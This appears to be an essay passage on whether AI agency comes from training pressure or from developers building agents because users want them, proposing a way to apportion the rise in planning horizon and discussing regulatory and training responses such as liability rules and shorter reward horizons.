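*Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives both explanations for the rise of agents: training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and companies are trying to make them agentic because users want it. Both can be true, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

Suppose the average planning horizon of models, weighted by how much people use them, rises from 10 steps to 30 in a year. Researchers could first run last year's models with this year's scaffolding. If the average reaches 16, better scaffolding explains 6 of the 20 extra steps. They could then weight those models by how much people now use each family. If the average rises to 22, the change in which models people use explains another 6. The remaining 8 must come from differences between this year's models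 and last year's. The shares would shift somewhat if the researchers took the steps in a different order, but the method keeps them from attributing the effects of customers' choices to training.

Those last 8 steps still reflect both the developers' choice of tasks and any push from training itself. To separate the two, researchers would need to check, as described earlier, whether agency also rose in models whose developers didn't need it.

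If AI systems are agentic because developers design them to be, governments and buyers can act on that cause directly. They can restrict which tasks developers train models for, require approval for agents that handle money, or make sellers liable for what their agents do. Such rules would have to cover all competitors, because a single company that held back would lose customers to companies selling more agentic systems, and the average system in use would still become more agentic.

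If training itself pushes models toward agency, rules for products sold as agents would address only part of the problem. Developers would need training methods that counteract it, such as *MONA*'s shorter reward horizon or LawZero's consequence invariance. They would also have to test models that nobody intended to be agents.
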